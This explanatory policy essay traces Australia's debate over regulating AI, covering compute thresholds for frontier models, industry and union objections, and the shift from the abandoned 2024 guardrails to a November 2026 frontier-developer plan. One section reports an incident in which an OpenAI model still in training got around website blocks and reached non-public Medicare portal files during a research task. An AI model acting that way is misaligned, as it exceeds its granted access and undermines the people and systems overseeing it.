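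Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected this change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes its training is more efficient.

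Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may still exceed the 10^26 threshold. The figures therefore show that the threshold misses models near the top, but not that it misses the most dangerous model of the year.

Outsiders know little about how much compute goes into training a model, because laboratories usually keep the figure secret for competitive reasons. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and lowered the guess after Anthropic's announcement. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's compute. A regulator cannot reliably apply a compute threshold unless developers have to disclose their totals, including for models they believe fall below it.

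David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs on 30 November, saying it was about 100 times below the compute of leading frontier models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Figures Anthropic published four days later undercut his comparison, since models that advanced the frontier were less than ten times above the proposed threshold. His concern about cost remains, but it applies much more strongly to a rule with no threshold. California's revenue test is one way to address it, because it spares small companies the heaviest duties regardless of the size of their models.

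Replacing compute with another single measure would not solve the problem. Kaplan discussed a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for laboratories to set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss is a closer measure of ability than compute, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

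This rules out 10^26 as Australia's only test of a high-risk model. The 10^25 option looks better in 2026, but Anthropic did not say how far below 10^26 its most efficient models fell, and the same improvements in efficiency will eventually make the lower threshold inadequate too. With either threshold, the law would need a second way to cover a model, such as test results or a regulator's decision. Question 7 of the consultation had allowed for this.

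A rule that covers every model has the advantage that an efficient model can't avoid it by staying below a compute threshold. But the Anthropic figures concern models close to the frontier, and a training run of just under 10^26 operations is still more than 100 times larger than the one used for the smallest Llama 3.1 model. The figures support a lower threshold combined with a capability test, but they don't support requiring certification for a document summariser.

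The gap could close if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would then take about 5 × 10^23 in 2029, less than Meta used to train that smallest model. The projection is uncertain because some improvements may work only in large models. But if it is roughly right, a law that excludes small models now will have to cover some of them within a few years.

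## Objections from developers and industry, and what the government did

Some industry groups that answered the 2024 consultation accepted that high-risk AI needed new rules. The technology industry's association, the AIIA, supported "clear, risk-based regulations", provided the framework left room for innovation (*Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings*, 2024). The employers' organisation Ai Group commended the government's proactive approach but warned against undue burdens on companies, especially small and medium-sized ones (*Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, 2024). Other objections arose in 2025, when the governing Labor Party argued over whether to legislate at all.

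### Versatility and risk

The 2024 proposal treated all general-purpose models as high-risk, but a model's versatility is a poor measure of its danger. A narrow program that designs toxic molecules is far more dangerous than a small model that can translate menus, draft emails and suggest recipes.

The department's point that versatile models have unforeseeable uses is a reason to assess their risk, but not to assume it is high. Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024), writing for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, proposed weighing factors including the context of use, the effect on human rights, the severity and likelihood of harm, and the benefits to the public. The department's six principles had left out benefits. Under their proposal, a developer unsure of its own assessment could ask an independent authority to review it. If regulators applied this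 method to general-purpose models, they would probably class the menu translator as low-risk.

Researchers linked to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, supported an AI Act with mandatory guardrails. In their submission, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) wanted the government to be able to update "the determination of which GPAI systems are high risk" through disallowable instruments, which are binding rules that a minister or agency can make and Parliament can veto. Their wording implies that even these supporters of the guardrails did not consider all general-purpose systems high-risk.

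### Duties that depend on use

The developer of a general-purpose model often does not know what its customers do with it. Microsoft made a related point in the earlier 2023 consultation, before the ten guardrails existed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills (2023), Microsoft wanted a more specific definition of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products, to reflect that developers do not deploy them directly to users. The same reasoning applies to several guardrails. For example, a developer in California cannot explain to a job applicant in Perth why an employer rejected her, or add a human reviewer to the employer's hiring process.

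The best reply is to divide the duties between developers and deployers, as the department started to do when it left complaint handling to deployers. Farthing and colleagues asked for clearer boundaries between the two, and proposed that each should only have to take "reasonable steps" to comply. They also wanted the law to presume that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI is legally liable for its effects, unless that person can show otherwise. An employer that used a model in hiring would then be responsible for the hiring decision, and the laboratory that developed the model would be responsible for how it was trained and tested.

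Microsoft's description is also less accurate for companies than for models, because a company that runs a public chatbot on its own model is both developer and deployer and can see much of what users do. The objection is harder to answer for conformity assessment, since an assessor could certify only the model's general properties and the developer's procedures.

### Small and open-weight developers

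Michelle Ananda-Rajah, a Labor senator who had researched the use of AI to diagnose disease, shared Ai Group's concern about smaller companies. Sakkal (2025) reported in *Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation*, for The Age, that she was "trenchantly opposed" to Husic's model. She argued that it would stifle a local AI industry before Australia had built one. She cited Maincode, a local firm working on an alternative to ChatGPT, as an example of what the country could build. Such a product is general-purpose, so Maincode would have had nearly the same duties as OpenAI under the 2024 proposal.

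Farthing and colleagues suggested ways to make compliance easier: practical guidance, support for small businesses from a well-resourced regulator, preference in government procurement, and reduced liability for companies that comply in good faith. These measures would help, but a start-up with a harmless product would still have to comply.

The submission described in *Mandatory Guardrails* criticised the source of the problem, a single set of rules for every developer. It supported "meaningful obligations" for frontier developers and argued that a duty to identify and manage foreseeable risks could make a real difference at the leading laboratories. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity concerned with the long-term future of humanity, probably wrote it. *Mandatory Guardrails* mentions coordinating the views of a group called Australians for AI Safety, and Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025)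 says the charity helps to organise that group. If Good Ancestors did write it, the criticism is hard to dismiss as industry lobbying, because the charity worries about catastrophic risks from AI and wanted strict rules for the companies most likely to cause them.

Once open-weight developers have published a model's parameters, they may not know who is running it, so they cannot monitor every user or make users report failures. Several guardrails depend on a continuing relationship with users that these developers do not have. Publication is also irreversible, so a sensible law would require more of these developers before release and less afterwards, instead of exempting them altogether.

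### A small market

Opponents of an AI Act told Sakkal that local laws would do little to prevent harm because no major AI firms are in Australia's jurisdiction. The ADM+S Centre also said Australia had limited regulatory clout because it is not a significant player in AI the way it is in mining. A related worry is that foreign companies might release models late in Australia, or not at all, if they needed a certificate that no other country required.

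*Mandatory Guardrails* took the opposite view, that Australia should be "courageous" and write rules that shape behaviour around the world. This seems optimistic for a country that buys most of its advanced AI from abroad. But by 2026 Australia had land and energy that AI companies wanted for data centres. In April Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the government, and Microsoft announced a $25 billion investment, according to ABC News (2026). Industry sources told the broadcaster that Anthropic hoped for five gigawatts of new computing capacity by 2030 to help train its models. Anthropic would not comment on the figure.

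In October 2026, a parliamentary committee recommended that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

Australia's leverage works only on the few companies that want to build there. It doesn't work on a foreign developer that uploads a small model to a public website, though the 2024 definition covered that developer too. The small-market objection is therefore strongest against the broad version of the proposal, which would have placed duties unique to Australia on developers even though Australia could hardly enforce them.

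### Whether existing law is enough

Tim Ayres, who took over the industry and science portfolio after Husic, believed that existing legislation gave enough protection if regulators enforced it properly. He also told ABC News that he was "yet to be persuaded" that an act written in 2026 would be adequate for 2027, let alone 2030. Other opponents of an AI Act told Sakkal that new criminal laws were a better way to deal with specific problems such as sexually explicit deepfakes, a position that implies existing laws are not enough for those problems.

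Angus and colleagues replied that most Australian laws provide a remedy after a breach but do not specifically require organisations to take precautions beforehand. The consumer group ACCAN, in its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, supported an economy-wide scheme for high-risk AI that would apply before harm occurs. Edward Santow, a co-author of the Human Technology Institute's submission and a former human rights commissioner, told ABC News that privacy law was "dangerously out of date" because Parliament had largely drafted it before the internet. An act can address Ayres's worry about obsolescence by setting out general duties and leaving the details to instruments that the government can update, as Angus and colleagues proposed.

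The argument for relying on existing law is stronger for the high-risk uses in the 2024 paper than for general-purpose models. An employer that discriminates against job applicants is breaking the law whether or not it uses software, but a developer that trains a model with dangerous abilities may not be breaking any law, at least until someone uses those abilities.

### How the government dropped the guardrails

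Husic lost his place in the ministry after the May 2025 election, in what ABC News called a factional deal, and the proposal no longer had a minister committed to it. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic reform, had already made a submission on the guardrails. *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) covered the definition of high-risk AI and the legal options. In 2025 the Commission advised the government to pause the guardrails. Sakkal reported that the Commission thought AI could add $200 billion to the economy and was perhaps the best chance in a generation to reverse falling living standards.

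By August 2025, four government sources, including two ministers, had told Sakkal that Labor was moving away from new laws. Ayres was preparing a lighter approach that relied mostly on existing rules and avoided red tape that might hinder the government's focus on productivity. Unions, however, demanded legislation to bar AI from businesses that could not reach agreements with their workers. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, postponed the dispute by promising a review of gaps in regulation before the government considered a separate AI Act. InnovationAus' *News Wrap* observed that the review seemed to continue two years of similar analysis under Husic.

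Husic, by then a backbencher, kept arguing for the Act. He told Sakkal that it took "exceptionally confident logic" to reject an economy-wide approach to a technology that would probably affect every part of the economy. He called dealing with problems one at a time a "Whac-A-Mole" approach that he said the government would later have to correct.

The National AI Plan of December 2025 settled the matter for now. The government would not proceed with the mandatory guardrails, according to *Three questions to ask before you trust an AI safety claim*, and it would not introduce an AI Act. Existing agencies would remain responsible for AI harms in their own fields, according to the plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. A new AI Safety Institute would test models and advise those agencies but would have no enforcement powers. The government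 gave it $29.9 million, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*.

The plan dropped every duty that the 2024 paper had proposed for general-purpose models, including those for frontier developers that *Mandatory Guardrails* had supported. The government chose not to legislate, although doubts about covering small models would have justified a narrower law.

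Husic gave a different explanation in June 2026. "We blinked in the face of Donald Trump," he told ABC News, adding that the government was already under attack from Trump and Elon Musk over its social media laws and had decided to avoid another fight. Ayres denied that the Trump administration had influenced the decision, and pointed to the ban on social media for under-16s as proof that Labor would regulate big technology companies. Sakkal's reporting from the time partly supports Ayres, since it shows that ministers had domestic economic reasons for the change. Husic had left the ministry before the government made its decision, so he may not have known its reasons firsthand. But the two explanations could both be true, and Sakkal noted that the EU's AI rules had angered the Trump administration.

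In July 2026 the government changed course again. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised Australian Standards for AI. According to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards, on matters such as data centres' energy use and payment for creative work, and legislation would probably reach Parliament in early 2027.

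Husic said that giving big technology companies social licence was a path "sadly doomed to failure", as quoted in FBC News' *'Getting this right'* (2026), and SBS News used part of the phrase in its headline, *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026). He argued that self-regulation had failed for a couple of decades and that no company would adopt guardrails on its own while its competitors went without. He was speaking to Sky News the day before Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set out the government's AI plan, so his remarks are better read as an argument against self-regulation than as a judgment of the standards.

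### The Medicare portal and the frontier plan

In September 2026, the government learned about an incident that changed the debate. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that on 18 June, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around website blocks and reached non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model obtained no personal details, and the government has since published the aggregated data the model reached. The Straits Times reported that the model was a prototype still in training, and that OpenAI eventually alerted the government by emailing a generic inbox that staff checked once a day.

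The harm was small, but the incident fits the department's 2024 argument well. The model broke into a government system while doing an ordinary research task. OpenAI had not released the model, so a check before release would have come too late.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the parliamentary committee in October. He said the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model went online in a way it shouldn't. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, so at least one leading developer did not object in principle to a binding duty on frontier companies. The committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents.

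On 10 November the government announced legislation for frontier AI companies, which it defined as developers of the most technologically advanced models. They would have to:

1. maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
2. manage serious risks from their models;
3. allow independent evaluations;
4. report incidents quickly to the government;
5. publish safety and security frameworks;
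6. comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

A dedicated regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would evaluate the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The last of these duties addresses Ayres's objection that an act would soon be out of date. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the government would find people able to do the evaluations. His question is fair, because even the companies that build frontier models find them difficult to test.

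On the same day, the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the Medicare incident and accepted all of them (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). Albanese suggested that the government withheld the full review for national security reasons. One recommendation was to consider changing the criminal law, possibly by adding a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by their models. Information Age reported that Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Less than a year after the National AI Plan, the government was no longer confident that existing law was enough.

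| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including all general-purpose models | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Outside checks | Conformity assessment, which the developer could carry out itself | Independent evaluation |
| Incidents | Deployers report to developers | Companies report to the government |
| Training data, human oversight, labels and complaints | Included | Not among the six duties |
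| Enforcement | Three legal options, one with a new regulator | New regulator with significant penalties |
| Status | Dropped in December 2025 | Announced, with no bill yet |

The new plan covers far fewer companies. All six duties would apply to a frontier laboratory, but none would apply to the start-up with the document summariser, a law firm whose staff draft letters with a chatbot, or the company that makes the CV screener. Hiring was one of Husic's main examples of risky AI, but the government had dropped the 2024 rules for high-risk uses along with the rules for small models.

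The plan is stricter on outside checks and incident reports for the companies it does cover. It would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare incident quickly instead of waiting until September, and to apply its security controls to a model still in training.

The government has not published a compute threshold or capability test for deciding which companies are "most technologically advanced". Because the phrase is relative, a company could fall outside it simply because competitors overtook it. The duties apply to companies, which leaves open whether they would cover a frontier company's smaller models. It is also unclear whether a foreign laboratory that only publishes open weights would count as operating in Australia.

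Unions welcomed the plan. The ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* describes the new protections as part of the AI Standards legislation promised in July. The parliamentary committee's final report followed later in November with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. When the government announced the six duties, it had not introduced a bill or set a date for one, and it promised further consultation before giving more details.
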